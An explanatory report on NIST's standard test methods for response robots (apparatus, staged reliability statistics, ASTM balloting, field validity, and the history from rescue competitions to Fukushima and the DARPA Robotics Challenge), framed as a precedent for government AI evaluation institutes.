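# Standard test methods for robots as a precedent for government AI evaluation institutes

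## What is a standard test method, and why do governments build them?

A standard test method is an agreed way of measuring what a product can do. It fixes the equipment, the steps the testers follow and the number they record, so that two laboratories testing the same product should get the same answer. The method does not restrict how the maker builds the product. Engineers have had such methods for steel and cement since the early 1900s. Since about 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and similar bodies in other countries have worked on standard test methods for robots.

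A government AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. The UK AI Security Institute is one. Another began inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The robot tests are a possible precedent because they also required a public body to measure machines whose abilities changed from year to year and whose makers were the main source of information about them.

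### A staircase as a measuring instrument

The most developed of these tests are for response robots: remotely operated machines that bomb squads, rescue teams and soldiers send into places too dangerous for people. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, the project's web page, divides a test method into an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition. Stair climbing is an easy case to picture, and ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2011) covers it in full. (ASTM, once the American Society for Testing and Materials, is a private organisation that publishes standards.)

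The apparatus is a flight of five steps, each 20 cm high, with a landing at both ends. Testers can set the slope at 30, 35, 40 or 45 degrees and make the treads of wood or ridged steel plate, wet or dry. Side walls narrow the passage to 2.4, 1.2 or 0.6 metres, depending on whether the buyer is interested in building lobbies, stairwells or bus interiors. Builders typically use oriented strand board, a cheap wood panel similar to plywood, which has about the same friction as dusty concrete.

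The operator stays out of sight and hearing of the robot and relies on its cameras and controls to drive it to the top landing and back, as many times as the test's sponsor requires. The testers start on the gentlest slope and move to steeper ones. The metric is the steepest slope on which the robot completes every required repetition on every chosen surface. A fault occurs when the robot fails to finish a climb, when somebody adjusts or repairs it during the run, or when somebody tells the operator how the robot is doing. The number of faults allowed is a statistical question.

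The test design is public, and NIST encourages makers to copy the staircase and practise on it. Practising on the exact questions would ruin a school exam, but it does little harm here, because a robot that learns to climb the 40-degree test stairs has gained the ability being tested. The result covers only stairs, however, and no single test method describes a robot's overall abilities, so NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* advises users to choose 20 or more test methods to represent a mission.

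### What a test result leaves open

A test method has no pass mark. If a robot scores 40 degrees on a stair-climbing test, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough, and that decision belongs in a specification. ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023) define a test method as a procedure "that produces a test result" and a specification as "an explicit set of requirements". A bomb squad that writes "must climb 40-degree stairs" into its tender has written a specification, and it uses the test method to check whether the robot complies.

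A specification can set how a product must perform or how it must be built. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) uses the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the maker. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel even if it would do the job well. NIST's robot team declined to write a design standard, which it calls a "standard robot". The team grants that common equipment rules can lower costs and help products work together, but NIST also warns that they can hinder innovation, and robot designs were still changing quickly.

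The team is wary even of performance requirements when buyers invent them from scratch. A buyer may want a robot that is light enough to carry, strong enough to lift a heavy package and cheap, but no such robot may exist. According to NIST, such lists led "over and over again" to disappointment, excessive cost or both. It advises buyers to look first at what existing robots have achieved in the tests, then specify a combination based on those results.

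Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition quoted in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023). Testing can supply the evidence for that assurance, but Carnahan and Phelps point out that it does not include the assurance itself. A laboratory that reports a result of "40 degrees" has not certified the product. They also warn that certifying a coffee pot to a standard that covers only its cord is no basis for confidence in the pot's electrical safety, since the heating element may be the dangerous part.

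The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* follows world trade law in distinguishing compulsory technical regulations, which governments impose, from voluntary standards. But a maker has little choice about following a standard once a legislature cites it in a law or a customer cites it in a contract. Winfield and Studley give the example of the British standard for electrical wiring, which is voluntary but is also the most widely accepted way for an electrician to show compliance with the law. A test method can therefore acquire legal force without any change to its text, and its drafters may not have intended that use.

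### Who writes the standard

NIST is a national measurement institute, like the National Physical Laboratory in Britain and the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt in Germany. These institutes maintain their countries' measurement references and research how to measure new things. *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure* (Tassey, 2008) describes 29 reference materials that NIST supplies for measuring the sulphur in fossil fuels. Refiners, power companies and instrument makers calibrate their equipment against these materials so that they can agree on how much sulphur a fuel contains.

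The Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System* describes NIST as a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce that does not control other agencies' work on standards. This limited role dates from 1901, when the federal government founded it as the National Bureau of Standards. At the time, some European bureaus could write specifications and force industry to adopt them. American manufacturers and engineers resisted copying that arrangement, according to ASTM International's history of itself, and private professional bodies continued to write standards largely on their own. NIST takes part as an expert and a host. NIST's *Documentary Standards* reports that nearly 570 of its technical staff take part in the work of more than 300 standards organisations. NIST generally leaves standards to others, but the page names an exception, the Federal Information Processing Standards, which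 NIST issues for government computer systems.

Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, gives a less flattering account of this restraint in software. NIST tried to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s, then reversed course. Choi argues that this failure is why NIST's recent risk management frameworks are open-ended and voluntary and avoid concrete metrics. If Choi is right, NIST's success with robot tests is weaker evidence of what it could do for AI than it first appears.

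The robot tests went to ASTM, whose procedures grew out of a dispute over steel rails. In 1878 Charles Dudley, a chemist at the Pennsylvania Railroad, published a study of which steel lasted longest and recommended a formula for the company's rails. The steelmakers disputed his findings and objected to a customer meddling in their production. Some told the railroads to take the rails on offer or go without. Even the Pennsylvania, the largest corporation of its century, could not simply impose a standard on its suppliers. Dudley concluded that a good specification needed both the maker's knowledge of production and the user's knowledge of wear, and he proposed joint committees. According to ASTM International, that idea became the basis of the organisation Dudley later led.

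An organisation of this type is a consensus standards body, in which makers, users and others with an interest vote on the text. ASTM International's current rules give each company or other separate interest one official vote. They also bar voting producers from outnumbering the other voting members on committees that deal with products for sale. For the robot tests, NIST reports equal representation of developers, emergency responders and test administrators.

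A draft starts in a small task group. By the time a draft for response robots gets there, NIST has built prototypes and tried them out with responders and at robot competitions. ASTM International's *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026) describes the voting that follows. The subcommittee votes first. At least 60% of ballots must be returned, and two-thirds of the votes for or against must be in favour. The main committee then votes, with the same minimum return but a 90% threshold for approval, while the whole membership can object.

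Anyone who votes no must give reasons in writing. Morgan (2018) explains in a guide for members that a single negative vote stops a draft until the committee has dealt with it. The objector may withdraw the vote, perhaps after a change of wording. Otherwise, the subcommittee needs a two-thirds majority and a stated rationale to set the objection aside as unpersuasive or unrelated. If it doesn't get that majority, the draft comes off the ballot. A separate nine-member committee checks that objectors received due process. Committees must also review each standard every five years, and the stair test's 2011 text was reapproved in 2020.

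These rules protect buyers from standards that producers write to suit themselves, but they also protect producers. Producers may hold up to half the official votes on a committee, and at the final stage a little over a tenth of the votes cast is enough to block a draft. The standards that pass are therefore acceptable to most of the industry, which helps adoption but probably weakens some of the tests that producers would find awkward.

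The ballot also distinguishes a standard test method from a benchmark, the word AI researchers use for most of their tests. Winfield and Studley call benchmarks informal standards, which a research community devises and uses without formal drafting or approval. The same wooden staircase can be used as a benchmark or as a standard test method.

### Why a public body does the measuring

A manufacturer might advertise that its robot climbs 45-degree stairs. A fire chief cannot tell from this claim whether the manufacturer tested the robot on wet steel or dry carpet, whether it made the climb thirty times or once, or whether the operator was standing next to it. A competitor may have tested its robot under very different conditions. In NIST's experience, responders found it hard to "sift through the marketing", and many who already owned robots struggled to deploy them effectively.

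Swann (2009), in *The Economics of Metrology and Measurement*, a report for the British government, describes what can happen when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. They may buy nothing, or they may underestimate the risk and buy a bad product. Makers of good products lose too, because they cannot prove to a sceptical customer that their products are better. A seller whose product does poorly on some quality has good reason not to draw attention to it, and if that seller also controls the only means of measuring the quality, customers have no independent way to check. This is the case for a measurer with no stake in the sale, which Swann connects to the old tradition that the crown or the state defines weights and measures.

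The reason for public funding is separate from the reason for a neutral measurer: a test costs far more to develop than to copy. Somebody has to work out which staircase separates good robots from poor ones, try it on many machines and get the test approved by ballot. After that, anyone can buy ASTM International's stair test for $69 and build the staircase with materials from a builder's yard. A robot maker who paid for the development would be handing the result to every competitor. Swann notes that the fixed cost of such a project can exceed what any one user would pay, even when the benefits to all users together would easily cover it. A few large users might agree to share the cost, but fire departments and bomb squads are numerous and scattered, which makes such an agreement hard to organize.

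Swann's argument for public support is strongest for research into new ways of measuring and much weaker for building the instruments. There is little case for any public support of everyday measurement, except where sellers and customers want different things measured. Applied to robots, this reasoning favours public money for inventing the stair test much more than for using it to test every robot.

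Estimates of the benefits are large. Tassey, an economist at NIST, reports that benefits averaged 44 times the cost across 19 of the agency's studies. A later NIST summary puts the potential savings from meeting the measurement needs of advanced robotics and automation at $40.1 billion a year. Both figures deserve some caution because NIST carried out or paid for the studies, and an agency has reason to study its more successful projects most closely. The robotics figure also includes savings from reference data and other technical groundwork, not just test methods.

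### Three kinds of robot, three kinds of customer

The argument fits some robots better than others, and how much of the experience applies to AI depends on which robots an AI model resembles.

Standard test methods suit response robots best. The buyers are public agencies, many of them small, that need help comparing products. The failures they fear are also common enough to observe in testing. A robot that tends to get stuck on stairs will usually do so within a few dozen attempts.

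A manufacturer that wants a robot arm can try it on its own parts and refuse delivery if the arm is too slow or imprecise, and it bears most of the loss from a bad choice. By Swann's reasoning, much of that measurement can be left to the market. The safety of the workers beside the arm is a separate matter, and Winfield and Studley note that in Britain a workplace regulator and an international safety standard already exist for it.

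Many of the people driverless vehicles put at risk are pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who did not buy them. These people cannot use a test score to decide what to buy, and they cannot refuse delivery. Fatal crashes are also far too rare to show up in a few dozen runs around a track. When Winfield and Studley surveyed the field in 2023, existing transport agencies were responsible for these vehicles because there was no dedicated regulator, and regulation and certification were still being developed.

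## How does a response robot test turn a plywood course into a number?

A rescue robot may have to cross rubble, and no two rubble piles are alike. NIST's substitute is the stepfield, a floor of square wooden posts cut to different lengths, on which a robot tilts and loses its grip much as it would on debris. Jacoff, Downs and colleagues (2008), members of the NIST team, report that competition teams had been driving on stepfields since 2005. Stepfields were attractive because anyone could build the same rough ground, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Rescue Robot Obstacle Course* (2008), so people in Chicago could understand what a robot had achieved in Japan.

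In its 2011 text, ASTM International specified posts 10 cm square and 10 to 50 cm high. The robot weaves around two barriers in either a figure-eight or a zigzag. It always drives forwards on the figure-eight. On the zigzag, which was added later for confined spaces, it drives down the course forwards and returns in reverse. Each complete circuit without a fault counts as one repetition. Scores can't be compared between the two paths or between courses of different sizes. According to ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Symmetric Stepfields Terrains* (2020), the course can represent "modest outdoor terrain complexity or indoor debris". It does not represent the worst terrain a robot might meet.

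### Which robot, and who drives it

Before the tests begin, the testers record the robot's configuration, because two robots sold under one model name can carry different batteries, radios, cameras or arms, and any of these can change a score. Under NIST's procedure, the developer, sponsor or buyer picks the configuration and gives it its own name. The testers weigh the robot, photograph it against a backdrop marked in 20 cm squares, and film routine jobs such as changing a battery or a track. They also photograph the toolkit, and if a repair later in the week needs a tool that isn't in the picture, they add it, so a buyer can see what a crew would have to carry.

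The configuration then stays the same for the entire set of tests. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* justifies this rule as a way to capture trade-offs. Without it, a developer could remove the arm for the stairs and reattach it for the lifting test. NIST's guide has two separate entries for one small robot, the Dragon Runner, one for its basic form and one for the robot with a stair-climbing kit and external antennas. Any change of configuration means repeating the whole set, but a developer who returns with an improved version of the same configuration faces only a few tests from each group.

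The developer also supplies the driver, and has every reason to choose a good one. NIST wants an "expert" so that the result can stand as the best the robot can do. According to the guide, "No robot developer should promise any more". A fire department's own crew will probably do worse at first, and NIST suggests that they track their progress as a percentage of the expert's result.

Drivers may practise on the course beforehand, even while standing beside it. During the test they work out of sight of the robot, as on the stairs. RoboCupRescue (2023), the rulebook of a competition that uses the same kind of test lanes, also forbids any communication with them during the test. The test measures the robot, the control unit and the driver together, so a clumsy interface lowers the score just as a weak motor does. This is fair to the buyer, who will have to use both.

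### Ten, twenty or thirty repetitions

NIST's guide includes a fictional test form for a 45-degree staircase. The robot climbs six times without trouble, but on the seventh its right track comes off. The driver can then call a field maintenance reset, which means leaving the control station, taking the robot back to the start and working on it for up to ten minutes. Spare parts are not allowed, except for things like tape and cable ties, and every repair goes on a separate form. On the thirteenth repetition the robot flips over. On the twenty-second the testers pause to replace a safety rope, which does not count against the robot. On the twenty-eighth its camera falls off. The robot passes with 27 successes and 3 failures.

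To pass, in this sense, is only to establish a result at one setting of the apparatus. The rule works in stages:

- If the first 10 repetitions produce no failures, the robot passes and the testers can move to a harder setting.
- Otherwise it does 10 more, and passes with no more than 1 failure in 20.
- If it misses that too, it does a last 10, and passes with no more than 3 failures in 30.

Newer forms handle faults more simply. In NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021), a faulted repetition scores nothing, the clock keeps running, and the driver goes on to the next start point. The limits of 0, 1 and 3 are unchanged. ASTM International's 2020 text ranks the completeness score as most important, followed by reliability and then efficiency, or speed, which comes last because NIST does not want every trial to become a race. On the newer forms, completeness is the number of successful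 repetitions and reliability is the share of attempts that succeeded, so the fictional robot would get 27 and 90%.

The stated aim of the staged rule is "80% reliability with 80% confidence". To see where that comes from, suppose that a robot succeeds on each repetition with probability r, and that no repetition influences another. The chance of at most k failures in n repetitions is then a binomial sum:

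P(at most k failures in n) = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − r)^i × r^(n − i), for i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n repetitions fail. Take a robot whose true reliability is exactly 80%, so that r = 0.8:

- No failures in 10: 0.8^10 = 10.7%.
- At most 1 failure in 20: 0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19 = 6.9%.
- At most 3 failures in 30: the sum has four terms and comes to 12.3%.

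The robot does not face just one of these hurdles, though. It gets up to three chances, and simply adding the percentages would count some runs more than once, since a robot with a clean first ten might also have stayed within 3 failures in 30. The routes to a pass that do not overlap are these:

- A clean first ten has a probability of 10.7%.
- One failure in the first ten and none in the second has a probability of 0.268 × 0.107 = 2.9%.
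- A pass only at the final count has a probability of 5.9%. The robot either has two failures after 20 repetitions and at most one more in the last ten (3.9%), or has three after 20 and then a clean last ten (2.0%). Both figures leave out robots that had a clean first ten, because they have already passed.

The total is 19.5%, so a robot with exactly 80% reliability fails the test about 80.5% of the time, and a less reliable robot fails more often. A pass gives 80% confidence in this sense. It does not mean that a robot that has passed is 80% likely to be reliable, because that likelihood also depends on how many poor robots are tested.

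The same arithmetic shows how the rule treats better and worse robots:

| True reliability | Passes after the first ten | Passes at some stage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 35% | 70% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% |

The staging saves time with very good robots, most of which need only ten repetitions. But a good robot that succeeds 90% of the time over the long run still fails the rule in about 30% of trials.

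NIST's documents give slightly different targets. The fictional stair form is headed 80%/85%, while the text of the same guide gives 80% and 80%. The calculation suggests a possible reason, since each limit on its own gives more than 85% confidence but the staged rule as a whole gives only about 80%.

### Where the confidence figure is too generous

The 80% confidence figure holds for a single trial, but NIST lets a robot attempt each test "as many times as necessary to attain a satisfactory result". NIST limits the effect of retries by requiring the full 30 repetitions in every trial after the first. Even so, a robot that is exactly 80% reliable has about a 29% chance of passing at least one of two trials, and a 38% chance with three. If the developer releases only the one success out of three trials, the real confidence is nearer 60% than 80%. The form has a box for the trial number, so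 a careful buyer can see that a result came from a third attempt.

The assumption that repetitions are independent is also doubtful. Batteries run down over half an hour, tracks work loose, and drivers improve or get tired. A robot may also have good and bad days. If it is 95% reliable on half its days and 65% reliable on the other half, its long-run reliability is 80%, but it passes the staged rule only about 48% of the time, because it nearly always passes on a good day and rarely on a bad one. A buyer learns less from thirty repetitions in one afternoon than from thirty spread over several weeks. NIST's exercises partly compensate by spreading 20 or 30 different tests over most of a week, and the week's repair forms can reveal a track that keeps coming off.

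### From the form to the database

While the robot is on the course, the testers record up to four synchronised videos on one screen, showing the robot from at least two angles, the driver's view, and what the driver is trying to do. The recording settles arguments about whether a driver's command or a mechanical fault caused a failure. NIST also uses it for training, because novices who have seen a mistake only through the robot's camera usually misjudge what went wrong.

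The data then typically go through five reviews. Right after the trial, the test administrator and the driver check the form together, decide whether to run another trial, and both initial the form. In the next two reviews, the administrators compare the handwritten form with the electronic copy and agree among themselves on how to treat anything unusual. In the fourth, the developer checks the result. In the last, the test director reviews all the data alongside the video before the data enter NIST's database of robot capabilities.

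These reviews protect well against copying errors and later disputes. They protect less well against results that make the robot look better than it is, because the developer or the developer's driver takes part in two of them and the eventual buyer takes part in none. The sponsor of a test event receives charts that name every robot, while each developer receives charts that name only its own robot and leave the others anonymous.

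### Practice, thresholds and abstentions

NIST says on its web page on ground robots that the tests "are not intended to surprise anybody", and open practice lets developers find their robots' weaknesses before the official trial. NIST gives the example of a draft test for small scouting robots that soldiers would throw over walls. Developers had to throw their robots over a barrier 2.4 metres high, up to 30 times, and show after each landing that the robot could still drive, see and hear. According to NIST, they began "reluctantly", but some then changed their robots' wheels, sprockets or materials, and one gave its robot a way to keep its orientation in flight. NIST says the robots eventually delivered were clearly more capable and reliable than those first tested.

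Users set the thresholds, including the statistical ones. NIST lets sponsors change the 80% figures according to how well a mission can tolerate failure. Many missions can't tolerate much. If a robot has to climb a staircase, open a door and lift a package, and is exactly 80% reliable at each, it completes all three in only about half its attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). But higher standards soon require many more repetitions to check. A sponsor who wanted 95% reliability with 95% confidence would need 59 repetitions without a failure.

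A developer can also decline a test or keep a bad result private. ASTM International's 2011 text required the developer to decide before the test began, but NIST's guide allows a developer to withhold the data after seeing them. Either way, the sheet reads "ABSTAINED", with a note that the robot did not complete the test or that the developer will not release the data. NIST reasons that developers will try difficult tests, and learn from them, if they don't have to publish their failures.

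The mark prevents a developer from hiding the gap, but a buyer cannot tell from it whether the robot has no arm, never tried the test, or failed it ten times. NIST advises buyers to count the test as failed if the ability is critical to the mission. Buyers who do this give developers a reason to publish mediocre results, since a mediocre score is better than a presumed failure.

Abstentions would be easier to exploit if each robot took only one or two tests. A full evaluation has 20 to 30, most of which take less than an hour, even where the buyer regards only 5 to 10 as critical. The rest are included because improving one ability often makes another worse. A robot can also do well at one task and badly at another that seems closely related. NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* reports one set of results in which 16 robots searched a maze for 20 targets. Each robot found between 65% and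 100% of the targets, but could identify anywhere from 26% to 100% of those it found. A buyer who looked only at how well the robots got around the maze would have missed most of the difference between them.

### Do course scores predict field performance?

NIST says that a robot and driver who cannot complete the chosen tests are unlikely to manage the real task, and that those who complete them reliably are "much more likely" to succeed in the field, even though real sites are more complicated. In Robohub's *RoboCupRescue an interview with Adam Jacoff* (2025), NIST's test director compares the course to an obstacle course for "a robot driver's license". The comparison is apt because a driving test also screens some people out without showing that those who pass will drive well in snow.

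The negative half of the claim sounds almost self-evident, but it depends on choosing tests that the mission really requires and apparatus that suits the robot. A small trial in Australia shows how this can go wrong. Mann, Small and colleagues (2015), in *Standardized Field Testing of Assistant Robots in a Mars-Like Environment*, took six student-built robots, designed to help astronauts, to a remote desert station. They ran a selection of the NIST tests and then sent the robots over 106 metres of natural ground with loose sand, large stones and slopes of roughly 20 to 40 degrees. Four wheeled robots completed both the flat-ground test and the natural course:

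| Robot | Speed on flat ground (m/s) | Wooden ramp course (150 m) | Speed on natural terrain (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW Rover | 1.59 | Abstained | 0.27 |
| Little Blue | 0.47 | Stopped at 105 m | 0.20 |
| Miner | 0.34 | Abstained | 0.11 |
| Corobot | 0.36 | Completed | 0.08 |

The only robot to finish the ramp course was the slowest on natural desert terrain. A buyer who followed NIST's advice to treat abstention as failure would have rejected the fastest robot, which had abstained from the ramps. The plain flat-ground test was a much better predictor, because the robots ranked in almost the same order on it as they did in the desert.

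Four robots are too few to condemn a test, and the ramps were meant to measure endurance, not speed. Mann and colleagues also had to leave off the side walls because of the wind, and they suspected that some robots were too large for the ramps. They thought the standard tests revealed differences in design well and recommended combining them with trials of the actual job. (One of the researchers, Raymond Sheh, had also contributed to NIST's guide.) But the result shows that robots can rank differently on a test that looks like rough terrain than on rough terrain itself.

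The desert also caused failures that none of the chosen tests covered. Fine dust and dry air disabled a circuit board in one robot and destroyed the laptop inside another. A small drone, which did not fit many of the ground-robot procedures, crossed the natural course almost three times as fast as the best wheeled robot. It brought back a target object in 311 seconds, while the only ground robot to do so took 1,569. NIST has separate tests for drones, but a buyer who starts by choosing ground-robot tests has already excluded them.

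People who have competed on the course have complained about robots being designed for it. The builders of Karo, a large rescue robot, tested it at a fire department's training field because they thought the standard tests left gaps.

*Design and Implementation of a Maxi-Sized Mobile Robot (Karo) for Rescue Missions* (2020) argues that drivers get used to the predictable layout of the test lanes, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with them. Karo did satisfactorily on most of the firefighters' obstacles, but it suffered much more wear than on the standard courses. On a staircase strewn with heavy debris, its motors drew more current than their electronics allowed, and the team had to abandon the attempt. NIST's 2021 collection addresses that gap with a stair test that includes debris, but the problem of familiar layouts would remain because drivers can practise on the new staircase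 too.

Other evidence is indirect. In *RoboCup Rescue Robot and Simulation Leagues*, Akın, Ito and colleagues credit competition experience with making it possible to deploy robots after disasters such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. They are well placed to know, but several of them, including NIST's test director, have a stake in the competitions or the tests. Their claim also concerns the maturity of the whole field, so it does not show that robots with higher scores did better at Fukushima.

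A proper check would score a group of robots on the courses, send them to sites their drivers had never seen, and compare the two rankings. No published study seems to have done this for response robots with real call-outs. *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (Perille, Truong and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar but smaller check for robots that steer themselves around obstacles. The researchers used 3,000 simulated runs to build a model that predicts how difficult a course will be, then laid out five new courses with cardboard boxes and ran a real robot through them 50 times. Courses that the model rated as harder did take longer, and the line fitted to predicted and actual times had a slope of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. Cardboard boxes are very different from a collapsed building, and the model predicts how difficult courses are, not how well different robots perform. But the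 prediction could have failed, so it is a better test of validity than asking experts whether a course looks realistic.

### Taking the apparatus back into the field

NIST has long accepted that the courses need some connection with real work. NIST (2008) describes exercises at rescue teams' training sites as a way to "help correlate the proposed standard test methods with envisioned deployment tasks". NIST places pieces of the standard apparatus inside realistic scenes. In one scenario, a robot enters a commuter bus from a control point 150 metres away and removes suspicious packages of known weights from under seats, on seats and on overhead shelves. In another, it explores a disused missile silo, where the underground rooms weaken the radio signal, and reads standard targets inside barrels.

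Because the targets are the same as in the laboratory, the testers can compare the two scores. If a driver reads nearly every target on the test course but only half of them in the silo, the difference is a rough measure of how much darkness, poor radio and confusing surroundings reduce performance. NIST recommends building up to such tests in steps, from single tasks to sequences of tasks to full scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes. NIST also introduces variables such as lighting and visibility one after another, which helps to show what caused a drop in the score.

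An unfamiliar scenario is a reasonable answer to the complaint that robots and drivers learn the course, but a bomb squad that trains in the same silo every month will learn the silo. Scenarios also lose part of what made the stepfield useful, since another laboratory cannot build the same missile silo, and NIST concedes that their repeatability and reproducibility are limited. When testers run a scenario loosely, as a demonstration, NIST leaves the results out of its database. A buyer who compares robots in the database may therefore see how each one did on the wooden course but not how much worse it did in the silo.

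## Who developed, paid for and used the response robot tests?

The plywood courses began as the playing field for a robot competition. Adam Jacoff, the NIST engineer who became the project's test director, has run rescue contests since 2000. *ASTM E54.09 Homeland Security Applications; Response Robots Committee Update* (Jacoff, 2022) lists the first at an artificial intelligence conference in Austin, Texas. The contest moved to Seattle in 2001 as RoboCup Rescue, an offshoot of the international competition best known for robot football, and has since been held around the world, usually with one championship a year.

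Rescue robots had almost no record outside the laboratory at the time. NIST dates their first use at a disaster to September 2001, when four ground robots went to the collapsed World Trade Center. Tom Haus, a Los Angeles fire captain, watched robots fail on the rubble there. "They didn't have the mobility to go where we needed to go," he recalls in *Adam Jacoff*, a 2021 award profile from Service to America Medals. In the same profile, Philip Mattson of the Department of Homeland Security says people would turn up at an incident with a robot they were proud of, and the responders had no idea what it could do or how to use it.

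Presidential directives after 2001 made the problem more pressing by increasing federal funding for responders' equipment, including robots. In 2005 Homeland Security's science directorate began a multi-year partnership with NIST to develop the tests.

### From a rescuer's wish to a ballot

The Department of Homeland Security originally asked for a broader set of standards than it received. According to NIST's *Department of Homeland Security Response Robot Performance Standards*, the department wanted standards for developing, testing and certifying urban search and rescue robots, and hoped that some of them would make parts from different makers work together. It chose ASTM as the standards body. The hope for interchangeable parts seems to have faded, because NIST's June 2011 list of 36 ground-robot tests includes none for interchangeability.

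The work started with the users, search and rescue teams from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who supplied more than 100 requirements covering 13 categories of robot. Each requirement needed a metric, even if only elapsed time. The responders ranked the requirements, and NIST's engineers built prototype courses for the most important ones.

Each prototype test then had to prove useful on real robots. NIST wanted every test to measure both the weakest and the strongest robots, and to distinguish between those in the middle. A ramp that every robot climbs, or that none does, doesn't help a buyer choose. NIST therefore held eight large exercises at FEMA training sites, including "Disaster City" in College Station, Texas. More than 120 robots practised on the test courses and then went into the sites' training scenarios with responders. NIST says participants validated more than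 40 tests, at various stages of drafting, at these events.

After that the draft went to ASTM. The robot group first worked inside a subcommittee on operational equipment and later became a separate subcommittee, E54.09, which had 46 members in 2022. A few people held several roles in this process. Jacoff chaired the subcommittee while directing the tests and running the competition. Mattson, whose office was the main sponsor, chaired the ASTM committee above it. This arrangement probably helped the work progress, since the person who heard a complaint at an exercise could change the draft. But it also meant that the people who had paid for and designed the tests led the committees that formally reviewed them.

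### Six or seven years from prototype to standard

NIST's documents and Jacoff's committee update make it possible to date a few tests at both ends:

| Test or practice | Earliest date found | ASTM standard |
|---|---|---|
| Packing robots and equipment for transport | Partnership began in 2005 | 2007 or 2008 |
| Stepfields | Competition use in 2005 | 2011 |
| Sand and gravel | Prototypes in June 2011 | 2017 at the latest |
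| Driving on parallel rails | Prototype by about 2014 | Passed its ballot in 2021 |

The packing standard was finished quickly, but it helps rescue teams plan storage and transport and does not measure performance. A team that must work for days without resupply needs to plan how many batteries to bring, for example. (NIST's guide cites a 2007 edition, while a later NIST article dates the standard to 2008.) The stepfields and rails took six or seven years, possibly longer, because NIST may have built the first versions before the dates in the table.

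The number of published standards has also grown slowly. In June 2011, 10 of the 36 tests for ground robots were published standards, 6 were in ballot, 9 were undergoing validation and 11 were prototypes. By about 2014 ASTM had adopted 15 standards for response robots of all types, and NIST had about 60 more tests under development or review. In 2016 *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods*, in Occupational Health & Safety, reported that the committee was doubling the set of 15. In June 2026 Saidi put the number at "over 20" in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*. Saidi manages NIST's robotics programme, so this is unlikely to be an undercount.

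The committee spends part of its time updating old standards. In 2022 Jacoff listed six that were overdue for an update, including the shared terminology and the procedure for recording a robot's configuration. Five other tests had recently passed their ballots. Two of these, for radio range, were already in ballot in 2011.

Agencies chose robots using tests that ASTM had not yet approved, as the purchases described below show. The six-year delay would have made the tests nearly useless if buyers had waited for the final text. The ballot gave the tests a stable public text and a wider group of supporters, but NIST's drafts were useful long before the ballot.

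### What the competitions contributed

NIST calls competitions "a main driver of our process". Their most obvious benefit is volume. A competition can bring around a hundred trials in a few days, with a mix of wheeled, tracked and legged robots that no single buyer would assemble. An apparatus that works well with three commercial robots may still have a gap that traps a small one, or a scoring rule that makes no sense for a robot with an unusual arm. Student contests can reveal these flaws before the tests are used in a military purchase.

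The competition is also cheap for NIST. More than 30 teams and about 300 people typically attend the world championship, according to Jacoff, and most teams build copies of the tests at home to practise on. In Nagoya in 2017, the local hosts bought the materials and built the apparatus. The organisers arranged more than 35 ground and aerial tests in a maze of about 400 square metres. They planned to move the equipment afterwards to Fukushima, where it would form much of a new, permanent robot test site.

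The people who run the lanes also learn. A volunteer who has administered dozens of trials knows how to build the apparatus, when to call a fault and how to fill in the form, and NIST describes the competitions as incubators for such administrators. Their experience matters because a written procedure cannot cover everything a robot might do, and two laboratories will get the same result only if their testers handle unusual cases the same way.

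The 2021 event took place remotely, and teams filmed and scored their own trials. Each video had to show the robot and its driver, who had to face away from the apparatus, as well as a close view of the task, the view from the robot and a readable timestamp. Teams submitted hundreds of videos. This format let them produce checkable results without a NIST official present, although they could still choose which attempt to send.

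Competitions are less useful for judging what responders need. Many entrants are researchers, and Jacoff notes that RoboCup Rescue concentrates on autonomous robots, while bomb squads mostly buy machines that a person drives. NIST used the exercises at training sites to refocus the tests on responders' jobs.

### Fukushima and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The programme's best-known success story comes from the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011. Quince, a tracked robot from Satoshi Tadokoro's group at Tohoku University, had been through the NIST course several times. According to NIST, it was the only robot to reach the second to fifth floors of the damaged reactor building, where it measured radiation and inspected valves and pipes. Tadokoro told NIST that Quince "would not exist if there were no NIST test methods".

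This is strong testimony, but it concerns how the tests helped to develop one robot. The best chance of limiting the accident, in the first 24 hours, had also passed by the time the robots were first deployed, because operators needed several weeks of training.

That lost day was the starting point for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest with a $2 million prize. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted robots that could do more of the work without step-by-step human control, and asked NIST to lead the development of the tests. Jacoff's team studied the Fukushima response and drew eight tasks from it, including crossing a jumble of cinder blocks, finding and closing valves, and breaking through a wall with a tool.

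NIST opened a robot test building of 892 square metres seven months before the first trials, and its staff spent much of that time sawing and hammering there. They designed all eight tasks to fit on standard pallets, shipped them to Florida and reassembled them at the Homestead-Miami Speedway. Sixteen American and Japanese teams competed on 20 and 21 December 2013, and eight qualified for finals in June 2015. DARPA planned to make the finals faster and harder, without the power cables and safety lines that the robots used in Florida.

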